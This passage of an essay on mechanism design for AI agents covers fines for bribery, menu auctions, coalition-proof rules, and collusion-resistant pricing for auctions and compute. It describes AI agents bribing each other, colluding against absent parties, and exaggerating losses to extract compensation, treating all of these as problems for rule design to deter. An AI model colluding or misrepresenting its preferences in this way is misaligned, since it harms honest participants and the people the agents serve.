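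The agents themselves may be a better source of evidence. Agent 1 gains 0.2 from accepting agent 2's bribe, so it would gain more by handing over proof of the offer for a reward of 0.3. The fine on the briber must be at least as large as the reward, because otherwise the two could stage a bribe and share the difference. A public smart contract that makes the briber's promise binding would also provide the proof.

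Penalties work best alongside a rule that leaves little to gain from lying. If a pair of agents can gain at most 0.02, as under the median rule with only slightly rounded preferences, and the chance of detection is 10%, a fine of just over 0.2 is enough to deter them.

### Let everyone make an offer

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if parties have clear rights and can bargain without cost, they will agree on an outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start. By this argument, agent 2's bribe is a problem because agent 3 wasn't part of the deal.

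*Menu Auctions and Resource Allocation* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies an open version of bribery. Each affected party states how much it will pay the decision-maker for each option. Many equilibria are possible, but the decision-maker always chooses an efficient option in those where each party's offers correctly reflect how much more it values one option than another.

Suppose a neutral operator takes the offers in the three-agent example. Agent 2 offers 0.8 for A, while agents 1 and 3 offer 0.05 and 0.75 for B. If the operator breaks the tie in favour of B, no agent can do better by changing its offer. B also has the higher total value, but agents 1 and 3 together pay 0.8 for a result that honest majority voting would have given them for free. They would lose less if the operator returned the money to the group, though the promise of a refund could change what they offer.

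A rule can also arrange compensation itself. Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* describes a rule that makes each pair of agents compensate each other for the effects of their reports. An honest agent is then sure of the payoff it would expect from an efficient decision, whatever the others report. A group that lies therefore can't take anything from honest outsiders, and it gains nothing from making the decision less efficient. This guarantee concerns payoffs before the agents' types are known, so it is weaker than Schummer's worst-case condition.

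AI agents may make bargaining cheaper, but they still have reasons to mislead each other. Suppose A is worth 0.8 to agent 2, and agent 3 would lose 0.5 from it but can veto it. They could share a gain of 0.3 by letting A go ahead. But if agent 3 claims it would lose 0.9 in order to get more compensation, agent 2 may give up. Small losses spread over many agents are another problem. If 100 agents would each lose 0.01 from A, their total loss of 1 exceeds agent 2's gain. But if it costs each agent 0.02 to take part in the bargaining, none will, and A will win.

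Bargaining also favours agents with money. If agent 3 loses 0.9 from A but has only 0.2 to spend, agent 2 can outbid it, even though B has the higher total. Equal budgets for each decision would reduce this advantage, but then agents with a lot at stake could offer no more than agents with little at stake. An agent might also propose something harmful so that others will pay it to withdraw.

Some of the parties affected may also be absent from the bargaining, like the seller when two bidders collude. When agents vote on a shared treasury, the absent party might be a future member or a customer. Someone with a veto or a budget has to represent these parties, or the agents will bargain at their expense.

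### A vote, an auction and a pool of compute

For a vote among a few agents, open bargaining is probably the best of these responses if everyone affected is present, can pay and has a veto. A secret ballot does little there, because a briber can make payment depend on the result. In a DAO with thousands of voters, bargaining with everyone is impractical, but a secret ballot gives much better protection. If the DAO insists on a public record, it has to rely on penalties.

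A seller that can make unlimited copies of an item should post a price instead of holding an auction. If it has several identical copies and cares more about who gets them than about revenue, it could ask bidders to declare their coalitions. If it has only one item, a minimum price limits how much it can lose to collusion. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 9, and the seller won't accept less than 7. Collusion can then cut the price from 9 to 7, but no lower. However, the item will go unsold if nobody values it at 7 or more.

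For compute, a posted price per hour works well if the operator can rent extra hours when demand is high. If it has only 12 hours, it can set a high price and leave some idle, or set a lower one and ration them. The uniform rule needs no price, but it resists bribes only while agents can pay each other in nothing but hours. If they can also pay in tokens, the operator could hold a lottery for hours at a fixed price and let only the winner of each hour use it. If winners could transfer their hours, a briber could pay agents that need no compute to enter the lottery and pass on what they win. The operator should also be careful about setting tomorrow's price from today's demand, because agents would have a reason to pay each other to ask for less today.
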